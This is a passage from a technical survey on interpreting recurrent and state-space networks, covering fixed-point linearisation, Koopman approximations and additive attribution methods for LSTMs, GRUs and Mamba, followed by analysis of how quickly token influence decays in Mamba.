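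One of their tests is a three-bit memory task. At every step, each of three channels receives −1, 0 or +1, and the network has to output the last nonzero value of each channel. They trained GRUs with 100 units on sequences of 25 steps, with and without the linear system. A second task provides two streams of noise and a constant signal that indicates which stream to add up. They used simple recurrent networks with 128 units for this task.

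For the networks trained in the ordinary way, Smith and colleagues used the nearest fixed point and predicted only one step ahead from the actual state, because longer predictions diverged. But the linear system had to run on its own for the whole sequence. Averaged over ten networks, they report a relative error on the memory task of 0.290 for the ordinary method and 0.036 for the linear system. On the integration task, the errors were 0.385 and 0.009, also averaged over ten networks.

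However, the comparison involves different networks. The objective rewards a recurrent network for being easy to linearise, and on the memory task this changed the solution. An ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for the eight possible combinations of bits, with saddle points between them. Joint training made the eight points marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues close to 1, and removed the saddles. The same happened when joint training started from the weights of an ordinary GRU, so the low error doesn't help explain the original network. On the integration task, both kinds of training produced basically the same fixed points, so an explanation of one network probably applies to the other.

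Even on a three-bit memory task, a standard example for fixed-point analysis, the ordinary linearisation missed the next state by 29% of its length. The analysis may still identify the right fixed points, but its predicted effects for individual inputs are unreliable.

In the jointly trained GRUs, the left eigenvectors show which inputs can change the stored bits. For each of the eight combinations of stored bits, Smith and colleagues multiplied the nine leading left eigenvectors by the immediate effects of the six possible nonzero inputs. Essentially only inputs that would flip a bit gave a nonzero result. For example, if the stored values are −1, +1 and −1, the inputs that would flip a bit are +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third. An input that repeats a stored value has almost no effect, so its frequency and timing cannot be recovered from the state.

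Sometimes a single expansion point is enough. When Smith and colleagues used the system in a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every time step of every trial. They expect the method to fail if the computation cannot be described as switching between fixed points, and suggest using such failures to find the limits of fixed-point analysis.

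### One linear operator for all states

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, approximate a trained network's dynamics linearly without choosing expansion points. They use Koopman's result that a linear operator can describe any nonlinear system if it acts on functions of the state instead of the state itself. This operator generally has infinitely many dimensions, so they approximate it by a matrix $C$. They record the network's states on a batch of inputs, express them in terms of their principal components, and choose the $C$ that best maps each state to the next in the least-squares sense.

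They trained a GRU with 256 units on IMDB and fitted $C$ to its states on 64 reviews. Four eigenvalues were above 0.99 in absolute value. At the smallest of these, a component takes about 800 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size. They therefore conclude that the attracting region has more dimensions than the line that Maheswaranathan and colleagues described. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found a few other slow modes, which they left out for simplicity, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

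Naiman and Azencot suggest that one pair of the four components tracks positive words and the other pair negative words. When they applied the readout to each pair separately, one pair gave a value below 0.5 and the other a value above it for all 64 reviews, but two constant offsets would give the same result. Stronger evidence is that the size of one pair's component rose at words such as "mess" and "muddled". Another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad" and "terribly wrong", so it may be related to processing modifiers.

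The fit leaves out the inputs, which is the main problem for tracing states back to them. It gives no input Jacobian, and $C$ does not estimate the recurrent Jacobian. Suppose a network has the update $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, and each input is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The network keeps half of its state at each step, so less than 1% of an input is left after seven steps. But the best prediction of $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ alone is $0.966\,h_{t-1}$, because a high state usually means that the next input will be high too. By Naiman and Azencot's formula, this value corresponds to a memory of about 130 steps. Their eigenvalues measure how persistent the states are on the given data, and this persistence can come from the inputs.

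Padding may add to this effect. Naiman and Azencot padded all reviews with zeros to 1,000 steps. Fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews have 800 words or more, so almost every sequence contains at least 200 steps of padding, during which the state of such a network probably moves very little. Steps in which the state barely moves push the eigenvalues of $C$ towards 1. Fitting a second matrix for the inputs and leaving out the padding would remove both problems.

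Since $C$ acts on a linear function of the state, it also can't represent separate attractors. If a linear map leaves the tanh unit's state of 0.995 unchanged, it leaves every other state unchanged, including those from which the unit would quickly move to 0.995. A single matrix may therefore summarize a line attractor reasonably well, but it can't describe a network that stores bits.

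## Splitting a gated network's state into contributions from each input

Linear approximations lose accuracy when an input is large or when errors build up over many steps. A gated network's state can be split without an expansion point. The LSTM's cell update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, only multiplies and adds, so if the gates are fixed at their values on a given text, the cell state is exactly a sum with one term per step. The same is true of Mamba's state. But the gates depend on the inputs, and the methods below differ mainly in which input they credit with a gate's effect.

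### The LSTM cell as a sum

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, substitute the cell update into itself, starting from an empty cell:

$$c_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} e_{s,T}, \qquad e_{s,T} = f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1} \odot i_s \odot g_s .$$

Each term is the value the network wrote at step $s$, multiplied by every later forget gate. If those gates are all 0.9, a value of 1 written ten steps ago contributes 0.35.

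Getting from the cell to the prediction takes another step, because the network's score for class $k$ is $W_k\,(o_T \odot \tanh(c_T))$ and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and Szlam add up the terms in reading order and credit each word with the change it causes:

$$W_k\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{r \le s} e_{r,T}\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{r < s} e_{r,T}\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

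These credits add up exactly to the class score, but they depend on the order of the words. If two words each leave a value of 1 in the same cell, the first gets a credit of 0.76 and the second only 0.20, because tanh flattens as its input grows from 1 to 2.

Murdoch and Szlam compared this score with a gradient-based score and a simpler one, the change in $\tanh(c)$ when the network reads the word, which ignores the later forget gates. To test all three, they searched for phrases of up to five words with consistently high scores for one class, such as "worst customer service ever". They then built a classifier that looks for these phrases in order of score and returns the class of the first one it finds. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews and on WikiMovies, where the task is to find the answer to a question in articles about films.

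| Classifier | Yelp (%) | WikiMovies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from the cell terms | 86.5 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from the change at each word | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 57.4 |

On the shorter texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the two cell-based scores were only about a point apart, which makes sense because the network has fewer steps in which to forget. The results show that the cell terms help find phrases that predict a class. The results are weaker evidence about individual reviews, because each phrase's score is an average over all its occurrences, and that average could be useful even if many of the single scores were wrong.

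The term $e_{s,T}$ also measures the contribution of step $s$ rather than that of the word $x_s$ alone. The network computes $i_s$ and $g_s$ from both $x_s$ and $h_{s-1}$, so the value it writes on reading "good" can depend on a preceding "not". In the negation network of the previous section, "not good" lowers the count by 1 at the second step, and this method would attribute the whole −1 to "good".

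*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) extends the additive split beyond the LSTM. Its method, REAT, traces information through the hidden states to give each word a contribution, and it also scores whole phrases. It applies to LSTMs, GRUs and their bidirectional versions. A GRU has no separate cell, but its hidden state is a gated mixture of the old state and new content, $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot g_t$. Unrolling this update gives the same kind of sum, with $1-z_t$ in place of the forget gate.

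### What a frozen gate hides

All these sums use the gate values from the actual run, so they leave out an input's effect on the gates. Suppose a cell holds 2 because of the first input. The second input writes nothing but sets the forget gate to 0.1, where a neutral input would have set it to 0.9. The cell now holds 0.2 instead of 1.8. In the sum, the first input contributes the whole 0.2 and the second contributes nothing, even though the second input lowered the cell's value by 1.6 compared with a neutral input.

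The frozen split correctly identifies where the cell's content came from, but not which inputs determine its value, because it gives no credit to inputs that only erase content.

The gradient does reflect the second input's effect, but the estimated size can be wrong. Let the gate be a logistic function of a number $a$, which is 2.2 for the neutral input and −2.2 for the actual one. The derivative of the cell with respect to $a$ is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ at the actual input. Multiplying this by the difference of −4.4 gives an estimated change of −0.79, about half of the true −1.6, because the logistic function is flatter at the actual input than between the two inputs.

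### Relevance propagation in LSTMs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each unit. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to LSTMs and GRUs by adding a rule for products. The extended method gave better results than an earlier gradient-based method on a bidirectional LSTM that rates sentiment in five classes.

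*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) applies the same approach and gives the rule for sums. If unit $j$ adds up the values $a_i w_{ij}$ and a bias to get $a'_j$, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a'_j \pm \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and takes the sign of $a'_j$. A unit that adds 3 and −1 and has a relevance of 1 thus passes about 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second. The small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the inputs nearly cancel. For inputs of 1.01 and −1, the shares are about 92 and −91 even with it, and they add up to only 0.91.

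When a gate multiplies a signal, LRP assigns all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In the example, the second input again gets nothing. LRP improves on the plain cell terms in one respect, because it divides the relevance of the new content $g_s$ between $x_s$ and $h_{s-1}$. A preceding "not" can therefore receive credit through the content it changes, but not through the gates.

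### Separating a phrase from its interactions

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, divide the gates as well. Their method, contextual decomposition, takes a phrase and splits both state vectors at every step,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t,$$

where the $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone and the $\gamma$ parts from everything that involves other words. The first step is to write each gate as a sum of parts for the current word, the phrase's share of the previous state, the rest of the previous state, and the bias. Since the logistic function and the tanh are nonlinear, Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which one could add the parts. For two numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the first one's share of $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ is

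$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It removes the order effect of the earlier method, so two words that each leave 1 in a cell now get 0.48 each.

The second step multiplies out the products in the cell update. A term goes to $\beta$ if it contains only parts from the phrase, or one part from the phrase and one bias. All other terms go to $\gamma$, including those that combine the phrase with other words. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so did not improve the results.

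The erasing input shows the effect of these rules. Suppose the gate depends only on the second input and on a bias that alone would give 0.9. If the bias comes first in the order, as Murdoch and colleagues recommend, the second input's part of the gate is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. When the phrase is the first input, $\beta^c$ is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and the remaining −1.6 counts as an interaction. When the phrase is the second input, $\beta^c$ is 0, because nothing in the cell comes from it. When the phrase contains both, $\beta^c$ is 0.2. The erasure therefore shows up only as the difference between the pair's score and the sum of its members' scores.

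Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (87.2% accuracy) and another on Yelp (95.4%). They compared the scores each method gave to single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On the Treebank, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one) and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, contextual decomposition had a correlation of 0.52, and the others ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Agreement with a logistic regression is a limited test, since the LSTM was four points more accurate than the regression on the Treebank and must have classified some sentences differently.

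The phrase "used to be my favorite" illustrates the method. The earlier methods rate "favorite" as negative or neutral, whereas contextual decomposition gives "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The same happens with "not worth the time". Murdoch and colleagues regard the earlier scores as errors. Another reading is that those scores describe the word in its context, where it helps make the sentence negative, while contextual decomposition describes what the phrase would contribute without its interactions with the rest of the sentence.

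The result is still an approximation. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that it cannot give a word's exact impact on the prediction, and that there is also error in how it divides credit between the phrase and the interactions. The paper uses the small deviations from additivity to measure how strongly two words depend on each other. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared several attribution methods for LSTMs, using an arithmetic task as a sanity check.

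### Hidden attention in Mamba

A selective state-space model has no tanh between one state and the next, so its unrolled form covers the output of the recurrent part as well. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, take a single channel, which reads one number per step, and a readout $y_t = C_t h_t$. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, they obtain

$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = C_t\, \bar A_t \bar A_{t-1} \cdots \bar A_{s+1}\, \bar B_s .$$

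The numbers $\alpha_{t,s}$ form a triangular matrix with one row per output position and one column per input position. A transformer's attention matrix has the same shape and sets how much each position takes from the others, so Ali and colleagues call $\alpha$ a hidden attention matrix. Mamba can run without computing the matrix, and the entries can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

In Mamba, $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix and $\Delta_t$ is a positive step size that the network computes from the input. The product of decay factors therefore simplifies to

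$$\bar A_t \cdots \bar A_{s+1} = \exp\Big(A \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \Delta_r\Big).$$

How much of an input remains in the state depends on the sum of the step sizes after it. For a coordinate with $A = -1$, a step size of 0.105 keeps 90% of the state and one of 2.3 keeps 10%, which are the two gate values in the LSTM example. A single token with a large step size can therefore erase most of what came before it. The earlier tokens then have small weights in the matrix, but the weight of the token that erased them doesn't include this effect.

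There are also many of these matrices. A small vision model based on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 attention heads in a transformer of similar size, and each channel's matrix is itself a sum over the coordinates of its state. Ali and colleagues reduce the matrices to a single map in two ways. The first averages them over channels, adds the identity matrix for the connections that skip a layer, and multiplies the results across layers. As with averaged state gradients, weights of opposite sign can cancel. The second, Mamba-Attribution, also uses gradients for a particular class and includes the multiplicative gate that follows the recurrent part. By their measures, the maps explain Mamba about as well as similar maps explain transformers of comparable size.

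*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tests the weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ as a measure of importance in a 12-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long videos and combines Mamba layers with attention layers. To save computation, the researchers kept only about a quarter of the video tokens, using several rules to choose them. When they selected tokens in the Mamba layers by the size of the full weight, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 62.0% to as low as 53.9%. When they left out the decay factors and used only the match between $\bar B_s$ and $C_t$, accuracy was 61.5% in the same configuration.

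Jiang and colleagues explain that in some layers the decay pushes the weights of early tokens towards zero, however relevant their content is. Their test shows that a token's contribution to one layer's output is a poor guide to whether the rest of the model needs that token, since a token dropped at one layer is also missing from every later layer, including the attention layers. The test doesn't show that the weight misstates the token's contribution to that layer's output.

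### From positions to tokens

Even within one layer, $x_s$ in the hidden attention formula differs from the layer's input at position $s$, because a Mamba layer first runs a short convolution, which mixes a few consecutive positions, and then applies the SiLU function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(\psi) = \psi\,\sigma(\psi)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. After the recurrent part, the layer applies the multiplicative gate and an output projection. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trace contributions through all these stages in *LATIM*.

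The SiLU prevents an exact split because it is nonlinear and acts on a sum over several positions. The method approximates its output by applying the SiLU to each position's part separately and adding up the results. Two parts of 1 give 0.73 each, or 1.46 together, while the SiLU of their sum is 1.76. If the parts are 2 and −2, the separate results add up to 1.52, but the true value is 0.

With this replacement, the recurrent part's output at position $i$ is a sum of vectors $v_{i\leftarrow j}$, one for each earlier input position. Multiplying each by the gate $Z_i$ and the output weights gives the contribution of position $j$:

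$$T_i(x_j) = W_o^{\top}\big(Z_i \odot v_{i \leftarrow j}\big), \qquad y_i \approx \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j).$$

Mamba-2, a later design, also rescales the vector at this point. Pitorro and Treviso treat the scaling factor as constant. They use the actual values of the gate and recurrent coefficients, so the frozen-gate problem remains.

LATIM then turns each contribution vector into a number. One option is the vector's length. Another, ALTI, measures how much closer the contribution brings the sum to the full output $y_i$. A third, ALTI-Logit, follows the contributions through all layers to the score of the predicted word.

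Pitorro and Treviso tested the scores on two tasks with a right answer they could specify. In the first, small Mamba models with 13 million parameters learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, and the reference matrix links each copied token to its source and the two neighbouring positions. In the second, models translated German into English, and the reference aligns the words in the two languages. The table gives average precision for copying (higher is better) and alignment error for a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model on human-made alignments (lower is better).

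| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Translation, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Including the convolution and the output stages clearly brings the maps closer to the expected ones. However, the reference in both tasks describes a sensible solution, which may not be the one the model uses. A recurrent model could instead retrieve a word from a later position whose representation already contains it, and an accurate map of that model would score badly. In the translation test, the results for all methods except ALTI-Logit come from each method's best layer, which can't be identified without the reference.

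The error from the SiLU grows from 0.21 in the first 16 layers of a Mamba-2 model to 0.57 in the last 16, by Pitorro and Treviso's own measure, though they call it minimal. They also trained a version of the model without this activation, for which the sum is exact. That version had an alignment error of 0.46, compared with 0.47 for the original, and scored 83.3 instead of 83.4 on a standard scale of translation quality. Removing the activation may make such models easier to analyse with little loss in translation quality, at least for this task and size.

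### Holding coefficients constant to conserve relevance

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) apply relevance propagation to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They aim to conserve relevance, so that the relevance of a layer's inputs adds up to the relevance of its outputs. They start with the gradient multiplied by the input, which conserves relevance in a linear layer without biases, and look for the places in a Mamba layer where conservation fails.

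There are three such places. The first is the SiLU. For $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, the input times the derivative is

$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = y + x^2\,\sigma'(x).$$

At $x = 2$ this is 2.18, while $y$ is 1.76. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant removes the extra term. The second is the recurrent part, whose coefficients $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ also depend on the input and therefore add extra terms. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold all three constant, which turns the layer into an ordinary linear state-space model for the given text.

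The third place is the multiplicative gate after the recurrent part. Once the first two rules are in force, both factors of $y = z_A z_B$ are linear in the input, so the product is quadratic and the input times the gradient gives $2y$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by holding half of the product constant,

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\, [z_A z_B]_{\text{const}},$$

so that each factor receives half of the relevance. MambaLRP therefore freezes the gates inside the recurrence but gives the outer gate an equal share. In software, it needs only a few changes to the gradient calculation and a single forward and backward pass.

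The MambaLRP paper tested its method by replacing parts of an input in order of relevance and recording the score of the predicted class. With a good explanation, the score falls quickly when the most relevant parts are replaced first and slowly when they are replaced last. The measure is the difference between the areas under these two score curves, and a larger difference is better. For a vision model on ImageNet, it was 4.72 for MambaLRP, 2.68 for Mamba-Attribution, 2.43 for the averaged hidden attention, 1.22 for integrated gradients and about zero for the plain gradient times the input. MambaLRP also scored highest on text classification, with language models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

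They then left out one rule at a time:

| Rules in use | Film reviews (SST-2) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the rule for the SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the rule for the outer gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without constant recurrent coefficients | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the recurrent coefficients improves the explanation far more than the other two rules do. The baseline is the raw gradient, which captures the coefficients' dependence on the input only for very small changes. For the large changes in this test, ignoring that dependence gave better rankings than extrapolating it from the gradient. This result doesn't contradict the example of the erasing input, because it doesn't show how well a method would do if it measured the dependence properly.

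MambaLRP had mixed results in Pitorro and Treviso's tests. On the copying task with Mamba-1, its average precision was 0.22, the lowest of all, and its ranking of positions was worse than chance. But on the human-made translation alignments, its alignment error was 0.50, close to that of LATIM's best layer, and it beat LATIM's whole-model score in every comparison for Mamba-1. Finding the inputs that change a class score is a different task from finding the source of a copied word, and a method can be good at only one of them.

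Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to see how far back in a text a language model uses information. They gave 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens to Mamba-130M and had it generate ten more tokens for each. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread over the whole text. When the model generated 1972 as the year of an album's release, for example, the relevant tokens included earlier dates. Since the method divides only the content that remains in the state, it would not show that a token had caused earlier content to be removed.

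### Sharing an interaction between gate and content

In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint still under review, Kakati and Puhan (2026) also assign credit to the gates inside the recurrence. They work with VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as four sequences, running along its rows and columns in different directions. They divide up the difference between the class scores for the actual image and a reference image, rather than the class score itself.

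For a product $y = ab$ with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, the difference is

$$\Delta y = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b .$$

The first two terms each come from a change in one factor, and the last appears only when both change. Suppose we first change $a$ and then $b$. The change in $a$ adds $b^0 \Delta a$, and the change in $b$ adds $a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$. In the opposite order, $a$ gets the last term. Averaging the two orders splits it equally:

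$$R_a = \big(b^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta b\big)\,\Delta a, \qquad R_b = \big(a^0 + \tfrac12 \Delta a\big)\,\Delta b .$$

This is again the Shapley value. If both reference values are zero, each factor gets half of the product, which is MambaLRP's rule for the outer gate.

In the example of the erasing input, let $a$ be the gate, with a reference value of 0.9 and an actual value of 0.1. Let $b$ be the earlier content, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 2. The content contributes $(0.9 - 0.4) \times 2 = 1.0$ and the gate contributes $(0 + 1) \times (-0.8) = -0.8$. These add up to the 0.2 in the cell, and the second input now has a negative contribution.

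| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contextual decomposition, one input at a time | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Two-factor rule | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Actual effect against replacing only this input | 0.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 |

Each step back through the state multiplies relevance by $\bar A^0 + \tfrac12\Delta\bar A$, the average of the decay's reference and actual values. New content enters the state as a product of three factors: the step size, the input matrix and the content itself. Each factor's share of the change in this product is the term in which it alone changes, half of each term in which it and one other factor change, and a third of the term in which all three change.

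In VMamba, the interaction terms are large. When Kakati and Puhan kept only the terms with a single change in the three-factor product, the contributions added up to −0.7% of the difference they were meant to explain. The way an interaction is divided also affects the maps. Crediting the entire interaction between decay and state to the state, instead of half of it, produced maps whose pixel rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the original maps. Crediting all of it to the decay lowered the correlation to 0.54. In both cases, the contributions still added up to the full difference.

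#### Pixel flipping and the choice of replacement

Kakati and Puhan ran the same kind of replacement test as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, using 1,000 images not used for tuning. The main version replaces pixels with the mean colour, and a comparison version replaces them with blurred pixels. The table shows the scores from the main version and, for both versions, the 95% confidence interval of MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP.

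| Model | MambaLIFT | MambaLRP | Lead, mean colour | Lead, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 4.16 | 3.88 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| VMamba-B | 3.81 | 3.72 | 0.03 to 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

MambaLIFT is ahead on both models when pixels are removed by replacing them with the mean colour, but most of its lead disappears when they are blurred instead. Kakati and Puhan conclude only that MambaLIFT is no worse on the smaller model, VMamba-T, and equivalent on the larger one. The advantage thus depends on how pixels are removed, and neither method is clearly more correct.

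It is also unclear how much of MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP comes from its treatment of gates. Both methods use a rule for convolutions with an adjustable parameter. On the tuning images, setting that parameter well raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85, a much larger effect than any difference between the two methods. MambaLIFT's best score, 4.10, came from averaging its explanations over four random-noise reference images. With the mean colour as its only reference, its best score was 3.83, about level with MambaLRP. Without the adjustment for convolutions, it led by 2.05 to 1.89 with that same reference. Sharing the interactions may therefore help a little, but averaging over references seems to account for much of the final margin.

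The explanation depends considerably on the choice of reference. Replacing a mean-colour reference with a black one barely changed the total to be explained, from 8.94 to 8.93, but the two pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.11. The method is also slow. With four references processed one after the other, an image took 8.7 seconds on VMamba-T, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, though part of the gap is due to higher numerical precision.

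#### Conservation and actual effects

When Kakati and Puhan checked the sum of MambaLIFT's contributions at 138 points in the smaller model, the largest relative error was about $10^{-15}$. For MambaLRP on the same model, the median gap between the summed relevance and the class score was 31%, mostly because biases and other constants absorb relevance. These constants cancel when a method explains a difference. However, Kakati and Puhan also found that correct sums are weak evidence even that the code is correct. A deliberate error in the derivative of the SiLU left all the sums intact, and only a separate comparison with the gradient revealed it.

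They then tested whether the contributions predict the effect of changing part of the network. In one block at a time, they set a component to its value for the reference image, left the rest of the computation as it was, and measured the change in the class score. The components were the recurrent content, the input-dependent coefficients, and the memory carried from one step to the next. With noise references, the rank correlation between contribution and effect was 0.29 for the content, −0.09 for the coefficients and −0.11 for the memory. When they reset the whole recurrent part of a block at once, the effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 0.54 to 0.93 units of the class score.

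Across the whole network, the memory's share of the score difference averaged 30% with noise references. Removing the memory should then have lowered the score by about 30% of the difference, but the score rose by 29% of the difference. With blurred references, the memory's share was 56%, but removing the memory lowered the score by 15% of the difference.

The two-factor rule itself explains why such gaps are possible. Resetting $a$ alone changes the product by $b\,\Delta a$, which equals $b^0\Delta a + \Delta a\,\Delta b$. The rule gives $a$ only half of the last term, so

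$$\text{effect of } a - R_a = \tfrac12\, \Delta a\, \Delta b,$$

and the same gap appears for $b$. In the example, it is −0.8 for both inputs, which is why their contributions are 1.0 and −0.8 while the effects are 0.2 and −1.6. No set of contributions that adds up to 0.2 can match these two effects, since the effects add up to −1.4. For small changes, the gap shrinks with the product of two small numbers. Kakati and Puhan's measurements agree with this: when the reference was almost identical to the image, contributions and effects differed by at most 0.14%.

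The interventions may also cause some of the mismatch, because combining the state from one image with the coefficients from another can put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use. The two models are unusually simple for selective state-space models, with one state coordinate per channel and no output gate, so the size of these gaps in a Mamba language model is unknown.

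## How fast influence fades in state-space language models

In a Mamba layer, every later token multiplies what an earlier token left in the state by a factor below 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that an input's influence within one layer therefore falls at least exponentially with its distance from the current token. How much this limits a language model depends on the other layers and on the rate of decay, which the theorem does not specify.

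### The decay theorem

The theorem covers layers of the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where $A_t$, $\Delta_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ may depend on the current input but on no other. It has three assumptions. The inputs come from a closed and bounded set, the coefficients and their derivatives are continuous, and each $A_t$ is diagonal with entries strictly between 0 and 1. Mamba satisfies the last one by design, and so do many linear attention models, which are simplified forms of attention that can run as a recurrence. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest entry at any step, then

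$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C\, A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $t$ or $s$. The theorem is about the layer's output, but the proof first establishes the same bound for the state gradient.

The main step is easy to see from the Jacobians. With $A_t$ as the recurrent Jacobian, the state gradient is

$$G_{t,s} = A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\, B_s, \qquad B_s = \frac{\partial A_s}{\partial x_s}\, h_{s-1} + \frac{\partial (\Delta_s b_s)}{\partial x_s}.$$

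The first part of $B_s$ is the input's effect on how much of the old state survives, and the second is its effect on the new content. Wang and colleagues thus differentiate through the selective gates instead of freezing them. Each of the $t-s$ factors in front of $B_s$ multiplies the gradient by at most $A_{\max}$. $B_s$ can't grow with time, because the old state $h_{s-1}$ is a sum whose terms are each multiplied by at most $A_{\max}$ at every step, which keeps it below a constant times $1/(1-A_{\max})$. The gates therefore make $C$ larger but don't change the decay rate.

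In the tanh unit of the first section, the gradient vanished although the unit had stored its input permanently. A layer of this kind can't do that. If two input sequences are identical after step $s$, all later coefficients are identical too, and the states differ by

$$h_t - h'_t = A_t \cdots A_{s+1}\,(h_s - h'_s).$$

The difference shrinks at the same rate whatever its size, so a vanishing gradient here means that the layer has lost the input.

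The bound can be very weak, however. With $A_{\max} = 0.999$, it still leaves 37% of an input's effect after 1,000 steps. Since $A_{\max}$ is the largest value over all steps and coordinates, a single slow coordinate is enough to loosen it for the whole layer. A running average is an extreme case:

$$h_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right) h_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{t}\, x_t .$$

A running average gives every input the same weight, $1/t$, whatever its age, even though all its decay factors from the second step on lie strictly between 0 and 1. The original HiPPO theory treats the whole history equally because it contains a similar division by $t$. Wang and colleagues point out that S4 and Mamba took over HiPPO's matrix without the division, so their weights favour the recent past exponentially.

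They also infer that an SSM always gives nearer tokens more weight than distant ones. This is true of the decay factors by themselves, but a large early input can still contribute more than a small recent one, as in the first section's example.

### Measurements on Mamba and Pythia

Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of $|\partial y_t/\partial x_s|$ against distance for Mamba models of several sizes. The curves were roughly straight, as expected for exponential decay, both before training and throughout it. They conclude that the bias toward recent tokens comes from the architecture and not only from the statistics of the training text.

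The curves before training show that the bias doesn't need data, but they reflect the usual initialisation, which sets the entries of $A$ in $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ to negative whole numbers. With a step size of 0.1, a coordinate with $A=-1$ keeps 90% of its value per token and one with $A=-16$ keeps only 20%. Training could change these rates. It may leave the decay in place just because predicting the next word mostly requires recent words, which Wang and colleagues consider likely.

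They then compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the text influenced the last output more than those in the middle. In Mamba, the influential tokens were concentrated near the end. Over the nearest 128 tokens, the ratio of Mamba's influence to Pythia's fell roughly exponentially with distance from the output. Pythia also learned from natural text, so the difference between the models is better evidence of an architectural effect than Mamba's curve alone.

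### Retrieval, noise and depth

A steep decay should make early information hard to retrieve. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and asked two models about it, telling them to rely only on the document. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning. This fits the prediction, but the models differ in more than their architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the decay.

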